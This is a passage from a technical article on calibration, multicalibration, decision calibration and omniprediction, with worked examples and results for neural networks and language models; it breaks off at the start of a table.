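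Language is another way to group questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) studied eight model families in more than 100 languages and found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. Confidence was best calibrated when researchers read it from the network's final layer in English, but from a somewhat earlier layer in nearly all the other languages. A way of reading confidence that works well in English may therefore work poorly in other languages, and an average over mostly English questions would hide this.

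More recent work suggests that the choice of groups matters a lot. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, grouped answers by topic and by features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A second model identified these features by answering ten yes/no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

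The paper reports a real case much like our opening example. Among 87 answers about computer security with a topic-corrected confidence of 70–80%, the average confidence was 76% and 75% were right. But where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

The table shows Brier scores for Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks, using questions that Fedorova and colleagues kept out of the correction process. The first row is calculated from the model's accuracy on each benchmark.

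| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stating the model's accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Uncorrected confidence | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Ordinary calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

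The uncorrected confidence was much worse than a constant answer. Ordinary calibration fixed this, but on the two MMLU benchmarks the calibrated confidence was hardly better than the constant, so it did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Most of the useful information there came from the groups. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups improved the Brier score by 4.5% to 15%.

Topic groups mattered most on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, where the model answered only 21% correctly. After ordinary calibration, the average squared gap in the worst topic was 0.44, or a typical error of about 66 percentage points. Correcting by topic reduced it to 0.09, or about 30 points. Correcting by reasoning group alone reduced it only to 0.19.

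### Is the correction needed after ordinary training?

A well-trained model may already be close to multicalibrated. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They used nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups each, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They measured the worst group's calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

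On tables of data about people, such as income and credit records, the algorithms generally didn't improve simple neural networks by a statistically significant amount. They did help types of model that tend to be badly calibrated. But isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that fits a rising curve from stated to corrected probabilities, often helped about as much.

The algorithms were more useful on images and text, where the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a network classifying Amazon reviews, it reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.078. But isotonic regression did better for a model detecting toxic comments, reducing the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043 for the multicalibration algorithm.

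These were classifiers with at most 90 million parameters, trained on the same kind of labels that Hansen and colleagues tested them on. Some theory suggests that minimizing a proper loss this way can itself produce multicalibration. The true/false confidences in the language model experiments had no such training on the benchmarks, which may explain why they needed so much correction. In either case, it makes sense to try ordinary calibration first and then check the groups that matter.

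Correction can also reduce accuracy in practice, because questions set aside for correcting a model can't also be used to train it. On one mortgage dataset, the split that gave the lowest worst-group error lowered accuracy by about 2%. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to repeatedly rounding predictions to a small set of values.

### Who chooses the groups?

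No imperfect predictor can satisfy multicalibration for every possible group because, as Hansen and colleagues point out, one such group is the set of cases it got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the groups to those that a limited computation could identify from the available data, such as all combinations of four attributes. Their example is a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, and is right about both frequencies. The first city's mayor complains that the forecasts for its sunny days were too pessimistic, but those days aren't a fair group to check because nobody could have identified them in advance.

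Someone still has to choose the groups within this limit. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that need calibration for their own sake, such as medical questions, from groups that are useful because they reveal errors, such as answers with hesitant reasoning. A developer who omits a group of the first kind can truthfully call a model multicalibrated even if it is badly wrong about that group. The guarantee also depends on the outcome data. If past discrimination affected who repaid their loans, a multicalibrated predictor will reproduce the effects of that discrimination.

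Adding groups can make the predictions worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common kinds of case, whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6. The initial predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both predictions, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. If a second group contains all the cases, the algorithm instead makes the largest available correction, which raises the predictions for the first and third kinds from 0.2 to 0.8. All three kinds now have a prediction of 0.8, and the remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops with a Brier score of 0.32.

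### How much data and computation does it take?

Calibration alone requires estimating only one average, the base rate, and the data needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted calibration error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration requires about 1/ε³ when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. With a fixed number of groups, the data needed grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration, but the starting amount can be large because ten overlapping groups can divide the questions into as many as 1,024 combinations.

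The amount of data needed depends more on the size of the groups than on their number. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound for their algorithm, squaring the number of groups doubles the data required, while making the smallest group 100 times rarer multiplies it by 1,000. All of the data must have known outcomes, so if the data are an AI's answers, someone or something has to mark each one right or wrong.

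The number of groups does affect computation time, because the basic algorithm checks every group in each round. Faster searches exist for some structured collections of groups, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that in general the task is as hard as agnostic learning, in which an algorithm looks for a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance. Computer scientists believe this is intractable for many large classes of rules.

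### What happens when the questions change?

Multicalibration helps when the mix of groups changes and nothing else does. If 90% of the questions in our example become medical, 86% of the answers will be right, and the AI that always says 0.7 will no longer be calibrated even on average. An AI that says 0.9 on medical questions and 0.5 on legal ones will still be calibrated.

Calibration within groups gives no such protection if accuracy changes within those groups. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on each of their four benchmarks and applied them to the other three. In three of the twelve cases, the correction by topic was worse than no correction. When fitted on PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time, and applied to MMLU, where it was right 83% of the time, the topic correction raised the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432. The correction based on reasoning groups transferred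 better, giving 0.240 in the same test and improving on the uncorrected confidence in the other eleven cases, perhaps because hesitant reasoning is a warning sign on many kinds of question.

Detommaso and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantees cover only prompts distributed like those in the calibration data, not prompts written by an adversary. Someone who searches for questions on which a model is overconfident in effect creates a new group for which nobody has corrected the model.

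## When can people act on a stated probability as if it were true?

Whether an error in a stated probability does harm depends on how people use that probability. Suppose a precaution costs 0.3 and prevents a loss of 1 if some bad event happens. Someone who treats the event's stated probability, q, as true expects to lose 0.3 with the precaution and q without it, so they take the precaution if q is above 0.3. This choice is their *best response* to the stated probability.

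If an AI gives a probability of 0.28 when the true probability is 0.33, the user skips the precaution and loses 0.33 on average, which is 0.03 more than they would have lost by taking it. An error of the same size causes no extra loss when the AI gives 0.78 and the true probability is 0.83, because the user takes the precaution either way.

This user chooses wrongly only if their threshold lies between the stated probability and the true one. Their loss from the mistake is the distance from the threshold to the true probability, which is at most the error in the stated probability. Some users can lose more than the error, but *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds which imply that a user whose losses lie between 0 and 1 loses, on average, at most twice the ECE by acting on the stated probabilities instead of the corresponding actual frequencies.

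### Every bounded proper score is some user's loss

Any user of this kind defines a scoring rule that scores each stated probability by the user's loss after acting on it. In our example, a stated probability above 0.3 always gets a loss of 0.3, while a lower one gets a loss of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is proper because acting on the true probability minimizes the user's expected loss, but it isn't strictly proper because 0.4 and 0.9 lead to the same action.

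Conversely, any bounded proper score can be treated as the loss of a user whose action is to name a probability. Because the score is proper, this user's best response is to repeat the probability they were told. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes this as a one-to-one correspondence between bounded proper scores and the payoffs of users who act on forecasts. The Brier score is therefore the loss of one particular user, who has infinitely many actions to choose from.

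A good average score under one rule is a guarantee for only one kind of user. The overconfident answerer described earlier, which always claims certainty and is right 90% of the time, has a much better Brier score than the base-rate answerer but is worse for users with extreme thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper score avoids this problem. For any such score, some forecaster does as well as the base rate on that score while leaving some user substantially worse off than the base rate would.

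Calibration, by contrast, protects every user. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this protection as "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that users' average loss is what the predictions led them to expect, and "no regrets" means that they couldn't have done better by turning the stated probabilities into actions in some other way. The user who hears 0.28 when the truth is 0.33 gets neither protection. They expect to lose 0.28 but lose 0.33 on average, and they would have lost only 0.30 by taking the precaution when told 0.28.

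### Decision calibration

Full calibration is hard to achieve when a question has many possible answers. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each answer, and full calibration requires that, among all cases with the same list, each answer's frequency exactly matches its listed probability. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible lists for ten answers and about 20 million for twenty. Most lists would come up too rarely to check.

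Developers often check only the probability of the most likely answer. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that this protects exactly those users who either give an answer or say "I don't know", and who lose 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed smaller amount for declining. A doctor looking at a skin lesion needs more, because if the most likely diagnosis is a harmless mole at 60%, the right treatment depends on how much of the other 40% is melanoma.

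Zhao and colleagues proposed *decision calibration* as a compromise. Write p(X) for the probabilities that the predictor gives in case X, Y for the true answer, and Ŷ for an artificial answer drawn from p(X). For a chosen collection of users, the predictor is decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

for the loss function ℓ of every user in the collection and the best-response rule δ of every user with the same set of actions. The left side is the average loss the user can work out in advance from the predictions, and the right side is what they actually lose. This is a form of outcome indistinguishability in which the users are the testers.

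When δ is the user's own rule, the equation means that the user's average loss on the real answers equals the loss the predictions led them to expect. On the artificial answers, the user's own rule is at least as good as anyone else's, because the predictions are exactly right about those answers. All these losses are the same on the real answers, so no user has reason to regret not copying another's rule.

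Decision calibration is easier to achieve because users usually choose among only a few actions. For one user with K actions, it is enough to group the cases by the action the user would take and check that the average prediction in each group matches the actual frequencies. In our yes/no example, that means one check on the predictions above 0.3 and another on the rest. Different users divide the predictions differently, but always along straight boundaries, because expected loss is linear in the probabilities. This limits the possible divisions enough that the data needed to check all users with K actions grows only polynomially with K and the number of possible answers.

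Zhao and colleagues' algorithm works like the one for multicalibration, except that it searches for the division into K groups with the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes, rather than checking a fixed list of groups. It corrects each group by its average gap and repeats until no division has a gap above the tolerance ε, which takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds. The search takes the most computation, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundaries between groups with gradual ones and searched by gradient descent.

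They tested this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the network's probabilities implied, and recalibration nearly closed the gap. Decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The gap also shrank for networks that sort photographs into up to 1,000 categories, but by less, and with more overfitting. Recalibration therefore mainly helped users know what losses to expect. This guarantee applies only to averages, so a hospital can rely on it for its patients as a group, but a patient can't rely on it for their own treatment.

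### Omnipredictors

Neither calibration nor decision calibration guarantees that users will do better by following the predictions than by using other information instead. Suppose the bad event is a flood, with a probability of 0.7 on wet days and 0.1 on dry days, and half of all days are wet. An AI that always says 0.4 is calibrated, and a user who trusts it takes the precaution every day. But someone who ignored the AI and took the precaution only on wet days would lose less.

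| Rule | Average loss implied by the AI's predictions | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution every day | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take it only on wet days | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced a standard that excludes such cases. It starts from a class of loss functions and a comparison class of rules that choose actions directly from the available data. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss function ℓ in the class,

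E[ℓ(Y, best response to p(X))] ≤ E[ℓ(Y, c(X))] + ε for every rule c in the comparison class.

In other words, one set of probabilities has to serve each user about as well as the best comparison rule for that user. Developers normally train a model for one loss function, and a user with a different loss function may not be able to adapt it. Suppose the probability of yes is x/(x + z), where x and z are two measurements. A user who acts when the probability is above 0.5 only needs to know whether x is greater than z, while one who acts when it is above 0.2 needs to know whether 4x is greater than z. The second user can't work this out by recalibrating the first user's yes/no rule, but both can use the probability.

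The original proof showed that multicalibration produces omnipredictors for a broad class of convex loss functions, though not necessarily for non-convex ones. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a simpler argument that needs only two conditions. First, users' losses from following the predictor must be about the same on real outcomes as on artificial ones, which calibration ensures. Second, the same must be true of the losses from following each comparison rule. If both conditions hold, then

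actual loss from following the predictor
≈ its loss on artificial outcomes
≤ the comparison rule's loss on artificial outcomes
≈ the comparison rule's actual loss.

The middle step holds because the artificial outcomes come from the predictor's own probabilities, so no rule can beat the best response to them.

The AI that always says 0.4 meets the first condition but fails the second, because its predictions imply that the wet-day rule loses 0.35 when it actually loses 0.20. The difference comes entirely from the dry days, when the rule leaves the user unprotected and the AI overstates the risk by 0.3. The second condition is a form of multiaccuracy. For each action, the average prediction must match the average outcome over the cases where a comparison rule chooses that action. An AI that says 0.7 on wet days and 0.1 on dry days meets this condition, and a user who trusts it loses 0.20.

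If the comparison rules have yes/no outputs, an AI that is calibrated and multiaccurate over those rules is an omnipredictor for every bounded loss function. Achieving both properties takes about as many rounds of training as multiaccuracy alone, and far fewer than the best multicalibration algorithm known in 2022. But the guarantee compares the AI only with rules in the chosen class, so if that class contained only rules that ignore the weather, the AI that always says 0.4 would be an omnipredictor.

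### Measuring the harm to the worst-off user

Developers rarely know who will use a model's probabilities, so some measures of miscalibration are based on the user it hurts most. Kleinberg and colleagues' *U-calibration error* is the most that any user with bounded losses would lose by acting on the forecasts instead of the base rate. *Calibration decision loss* (CDL), which Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced in 2024, is the most that any such user would gain by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when the model stated that probability.

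In an example from Hartline, Wu and Yang, a forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, all of which are dry, and 49.99% on the rest, all of which are rainy. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0001, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. If each correct choice has a payoff of 1, they get 0 a day. They would average 0.5 by acting on the base rate and get 1 by acting on the corrected forecasts, so the U-calibration error is 0.5 and the CDL is 1.

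Large calibration errors can also be nearly harmless. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an AI understates each of them by 0.05. Its ECE is about 0.05. Our precaution user chooses wrongly only when the true probability is between 0.30 and 0.35, which is 5% of the time, and loses 0.025 on average with each mistake. The average loss is therefore 0.00125, a fortieth of the ECE. In general, up to constant factors, CDL is at least the square of the ECE and at most the ECE.

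This difference matters when outcomes arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. Hartline, Wu and Yang report that reducing worst-case ECE tenfold requires at least about 150 times as many forecasts in the long run. About 100 times as many is enough for U-calibration error and, apart from a logarithmic factor, for CDL. But neither of these two measures shows how much a forecaster knows, because a forecaster that always states the base rate scores zero on both.

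### Cheaper and broader guarantees

Until recently, omnipredictors needed far more data than ordinary models. In the 2022 method, the number of examples grew as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted excess loss. Halving ε therefore took 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much when training for a single loss function. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, closed almost all of this gap for a very broad class of losses.

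They replaced calibration with a weaker condition, *proper calibration*. A proper score amounts to a weighted sum of the losses of users with different thresholds, so they only need to check the average error on either side of each threshold, instead of at every stated probability. Their predictor chooses at random among several rules, so it may give different answers to the same question. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses threshold checks and multiaccuracy to obtain omnipredictors that don't randomize.

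When people predict a quantity, knowing its average may not be enough to act on. A cautious investor would treat a guaranteed return of zero very differently from an even chance of gaining or losing half their money, though the average is the same. In *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, Lu, Roth and Shi (2025) represent nonlinear loss functions, which capture such differences, as combinations of simpler functions and predict the average of each. For any loss function that changes gradually with the outcome, their method was the first whose data requirements grow only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. But the requirements still generally grow exponentially with the number of quantities predicted.

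Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, found that the amount of data needed also depends on how users choose actions. If users always take the action that looks best, even checking decision calibration requires more data as the number of simpler functions grows. If they instead choose somewhat randomly, favouring better actions, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on that number, because a tiny change in a prediction can no longer completely change what a user does.

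Randomness can also help when predictions are only smoothly calibrated, as in the umbrella example. Hartline, Wu and Yang show that if predictions are an average distance of ε from calibrated ones, adding suitable noise reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of √ε. In general, no other way of adjusting each prediction achieves a better order. In the umbrella example, the noise hides the fact that 49.99% always meant rain. It also makes the user's choices almost random, so they are right about half the time instead of never.

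Checking whether a predictor is safe to act on is a separate problem. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues show that no finite amount of data is enough to estimate CDL in general. If every stated probability is different, there is no way to tell useful corrections from those that merely fit chance, even if the corrections have to change gradually with the stated probability. But estimating CDL becomes feasible if corrections can never move a higher stated probability below a lower one.

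The result supports the common practice of making this kind of correction with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. The paper proves that the resulting predictor is nearly as good as the best order-preserving correction for every bounded proper loss, so developers don't need a separate correction for each user. In the umbrella example, where the higher forecast is given on the dry days, the best order-preserving correction is to say 50% every day.

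### When is a miscalibrated predictor more useful?

The direction of a calibration error can matter more than its size. Suppose an underconfident answerer says 0.9 whenever the answer is yes and 0.1 whenever it is no, on questions split evenly between the two. Its ECE is 0.1, the same as the overconfident answerer's. Users with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 always choose correctly, and everyone else acts as they would with the calibrated base-rate answerer, which always says 0.5. No user is therefore worse off than with the base-rate answerer, whereas the overconfident answerer leaves some users worse off.

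Feng and colleagues make such comparisons with the *informativeness gap*, the largest advantage that one predictor has over another across all decision problems of a standard size. The overconfident answerer's gap over the base-rate answerer is 0.4, reached for users with a threshold of 0.5. The base-rate answerer's gap over the overconfident one is 0.1, reached for users with thresholds near 0 or 1. Because both gaps are positive, the better choice depends on the users' thresholds. The underconfident answerer is a better choice than the base-rate answerer whatever the users' thresholds, because the base-rate answerer's gap over it is zero.

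U-calibration error and CDL are special cases of this gap. U-calibration error compares the base rate with the predictor, and CDL compares the predictor's corrected version with the predictor. Neither is enough for a developer choosing between two models, because a predictor that needs no correction may still be less informative than one that does.

### Calibrated predictions can still serve the sender

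A predictor can also withhold information on purpose. Suppose the company that sells our precaution also supplies the forecasts. The event has a probability of 0.6 on 40% of days and can't happen on the rest. With honest forecasts, the user buys the precaution on 40% of days and loses 0.12 on average.

But the company could group the risky days with nearly as many safe ones and announce a probability just over 0.3 for all of them, and 0 for the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the user now buys the precaution on almost 80% of days, and their average loss rises to about 0.24. They would lose about the same with no forecasts, because the base rate of 0.24 is too low to justify the precaution.

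*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in general. It gives an algorithm that uses past data to find the predictor that best serves the sender's goals, among the decision-calibrated predictors that can be built from a given set of models. With one receiver, the sender does almost as well as if they knew the true distribution of cases and outcomes. The paper's examples are benign, such as an electricity supplier that forecasts strain on the grid to encourage people to save power, but the method does not require the sender to share the users' interests.

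Allowing even a small calibration error gives the sender more room to influence the receiver's action. In one of the paper's examples, the true probability is always 0.5 and the receiver switches actions at exactly 0.5. Predictions just below and just above 0.5 both count as approximately decision calibrated, but the sender's payoff is 1 for one prediction and 0 for the other.

Proper scores and omniprediction both give some protection. In the precaution example, honest forecasts have an average Brier loss of 0.096, while the company's forecasts have a loss close to 0.168, so training on the Brier score would reward the honest ones. The company's forecasts are also not an omnipredictor if the comparison class includes the rule of buying the precaution only on risky days. However, an auditor needs access to the information that distinguishes those days to include such a rule.

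## When does minimizing a proper loss make a neural network calibrated?

Stating the true probabilities minimizes any proper loss, including cross-entropy, and the true probabilities are calibrated. This doesn't guarantee that a trained network is calibrated, because training searches only a limited family of predictors, such as networks of one size and design, and usually ends far from the true probabilities. Even the best predictor in that family may be miscalibrated.

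Some networks trained on proper losses are well calibrated and others are badly overconfident. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) identifies a condition that separates the two.

### A counterexample

According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimizes the log loss. Błasiok and colleagues show that this can fail even with a single measurement, x. In their example, the answer is no in half of the cases, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and yes in the other half, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of yes is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

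Logistic regression can't represent these two jumps because it always produces an S-shaped curve, and training sets only the curve's centre and steepness. The curve with the lowest expected log loss rises from 0.19 at x = −1 to 0.81 at x = 1. When this model predicts 70%, the answer is yes only half the time, and when it predicts 85%, the answer is always yes. Its ECE is about 0.12.

A flat curve at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, and logistic regression can produce one. But its log loss would be 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the S-shaped curve. Minimizing the proper loss therefore favors the S-shaped curve, whose gain in resolution outweighs its calibration error.

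The predictor could still lower its log loss from 0.42 to 0.35 without new information about the cases, by replacing every probability below 0.19 with 0, every one above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5. Logistic regression cannot make this replacement.

### The post-processing gap

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its stated probabilities would lower its expected loss.

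A predictor is calibrated exactly when relabelling its predictions can't lower its expected loss under a strictly proper loss. If it is calibrated, the answer is yes in a fraction v of the cases where it predicts v, so v is the best single probability for that group and relabelling can't help. If it is miscalibrated, then for some v the actual frequency is a different value f, and relabelling v as f lowers the loss because the loss is strictly proper.

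The predictor therefore only has to be one that relabelling can't improve, not the best possible one. A decision tree uses a series of tests to sort cases into groups and gives each group a probability. It can meet this condition easily because relabelling only changes those probabilities.

Neural networks can't make arbitrarily abrupt changes to their outputs, so Błasiok and colleagues also consider gradual relabelling. As before, v is the stated probability and a is the outcome. An adjustment replaces v with v + s(v), where the shift s(v) may not change faster than v does and the result has to stay between 0 and 1. The *post-processing gap* is the most that such an adjustment could save:

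post-processing gap = average of (v − a)² − lowest possible average of (v + s(v) − a)².

Their main theorem bounds this gap on both sides using the smooth calibration error:

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

To see why, expand the square. The shift lowers the average loss by

2 × average of s(v)(a − v) − average of s(v)².

The smooth calibration error, C, is the largest average of w(v)(a − v) over gradual weights w. The shifts obey the same limits as those weights, so no shift can lower the loss by more than 2C. With the weights w that produce C, shifting each probability by C × w(v) lowers the loss by at least 2C² − C² = C², which gives the other bound. If a shifted value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end lowers the loss further.

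Neither constant can be improved. A predictor that says 0.6 for every fair coin flip has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, which is exactly the square of the error. The earlier predictor, which says 0.51 for a true statement and 0.49 for a false one, is at the other extreme. The best gradual adjustment moves its answers to 0.52 and 0.48, which gives a gap of 0.0097, almost twice its smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

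The theorem lets us infer calibration from the loss alone. If no gradual adjustment would lower a predictor's squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01, even if its answers are far from the true probabilities.

Cross-entropy needs a slightly different definition because the log loss is very sensitive near 0 and 1. The overconfident answerer that claims certainty and is right 90% of the time has a smooth calibration error of only 0.05, yet saying 0.9 and 0.1 instead would lower its log loss from infinity to 0.33. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment to the *logit*, log(v/(1 − v)), which is the number a network computes before converting it to a probability. With this change, the gap is at least twice the square of the smooth calibration error. For example, if adjusting the logits can't lower the log loss by more than 0.02, the smooth calibration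 error is at most 0.1.

### Why large networks might have a small gap

Each layer of a neural network transforms the output of the one before, so a few extra layers are enough to make a gradual adjustment. Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons why a well-trained network might already have made any such adjustment that is worthwhile.

One is that the developers of a leading network would probably have added a layer and retrained it if doing so would noticeably lower its loss. This assumes that they can train the extra layer well enough to find the improvement.

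Another reason comes from training that penalizes complexity, for which they have a proof. Suppose training minimizes the squared loss plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity, and that any gradual adjustment adds at most one unit. An adjustment that reduced the loss by more than λ would lower this total, so the predictor that minimizes the total has a gap of at most λ. Its smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ. Ordinary network training has no explicit complexity penalty, but many researchers suspect that it favours simple networks anyway.

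The last reason concerns the training algorithm, which reduces the loss through many small changes to the network's parameters. In a deep network, the algorithm may easily find a way to adjust the outputs, and if so, it would have done this by the end of training. Błasiok and colleagues stress that this is speculative, and they have no complete proof that ordinary training makes a network calibrated.

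These arguments require a family of predictors that contains the adjusted versions of its own members. Logistic regression doesn't meet this requirement, and neither do some more flexible methods. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) extends the proof about penalized training to finite data and a standard penalty. It also examines kernel methods, which predict by comparing each new case with the training cases. They meet the requirement for one common kernel with a single input, but not with several inputs or with another popular kernel. The paper proves that the calibration error still shrinks in those cases, but more slowly.

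### Overconfident image classifiers

The theory requires a small gap on new data, but training directly reduces only the loss on the training data. This difference helps explain why the calibration of image classifiers has varied so much over time.

A 2005 study found that small neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes/no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that much larger networks were not. On a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, a 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Calibration error also grew when the layers were wider and when training penalized large parameters less.

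Guo and colleagues explain how this happens. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. On new images, where it still makes mistakes, this extra confidence increases the log loss but not necessarily the number of mistakes. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

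Adjusting a single number removed almost all of this miscalibration. Guo and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant, the *temperature*, chosen to minimize the log loss on separate images. In a yes/no problem, a temperature of 2 would turn a stated probability of 99% into about 91%. Dividing by the fitted temperature reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing which category it ranked first. In terms of the later theory, the network had a large post-processing gap on new images, and this adjustment closed most of it.

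In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were almost always well calibrated on their training data, even early in training when they still made many mistakes on it. The difference in ECE between test and training data was no larger than the difference in error rate. They observed these patterns in experiments and don't claim that they always hold.

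In one experiment, a network learned to tell cars from trucks by training repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early in training, its error rate on test images was above 20%, but its ECE was below 5%. As it memorized the training images, its ECE on them fell towards zero, while its ECE on test images rose until it was close to the error rate, as one would expect of a network that assigns near certainty to every answer. A network trained on new images throughout remained well calibrated.

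Later image classifiers were better calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several of the newest families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the improvement to very large training datasets, which keep the training loss close to the loss on new data.

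The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of the same models that were first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one model, the ECE after choosing the best temperature was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. Minderer and colleagues suggest that the network's design matters more. However, all of these versions finished their training on the same 1.3 million images, so the experiment doesn't show how the amount of data in that last stage affects calibration.

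### Calibration within groups

The same reasoning extends to multicalibration. If a network is miscalibrated on a group that a small network could identify, adding that small network as a correction would lower the loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* proves a theorem based on this argument.

Suppose a network with n nodes (its basic computing units) has the lowest squared loss possible for its size. The theorem then applies to every group that a network with k nodes could identify from the case and the stated probability. The calibration error on each such group, multiplied by the group's share of all cases, is at most √α. This holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

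As with the correction algorithm for multicalibration, the proof relies on the fact that the loss can't fall forever. If the calibration error were above the limit, a network with about k more nodes could have a loss more than α lower, which can be true at only a limited number of network sizes. With k = 100 and α = 0.0001, there are at most about a million such sizes, or 0.1% of the sizes up to a billion. At any other size, the average error on a group that makes up a tenth of all cases is at most 0.1. Adding a small penalty to the loss for each node avoids the problematic sizes altogether.

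This fits Hansen and colleagues' finding that correcting simple networks for groups often brought little benefit. But the theorem applies to networks that minimize the loss over the whole population, not to networks trained on limited data. The paper warns against concluding from it that fairness "comes for free".

### From tokens to meanings

Base models train on cross-entropy, usually with so much text that the training loss is close to the loss on new text, so the theory suggests they should be calibrated about the next token. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so calibration about the next token is enough for calibration about the answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on such questions.

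Open questions are harder because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) handles this with a *collapsing function*, which assigns each response to a group. The theory allows any grouping, but the most useful one groups responses by meaning.

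A model's *semantic confidence* on a question is the total probability of the responses in its most likely group. The model is *semantically calibrated* if, among questions where this confidence is 70%, its most likely answer is right 70% of the time. Semantic confidence measures what the model tends to write, which can differ from any confidence it states in words.

Base models are trained without any reference to meanings, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it using the post-processing gap. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could lower its log loss by making every phrasing of its most likely answer somewhat less probable on those questions. If this change is easy to learn, training should already have made it.

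However, a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has written anything. This requires predicting how likely it is to end up with a "Paris" answer, but not whether Paris is correct. The main prediction is therefore that a base model will be semantically calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

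Only part of this argument is proved.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
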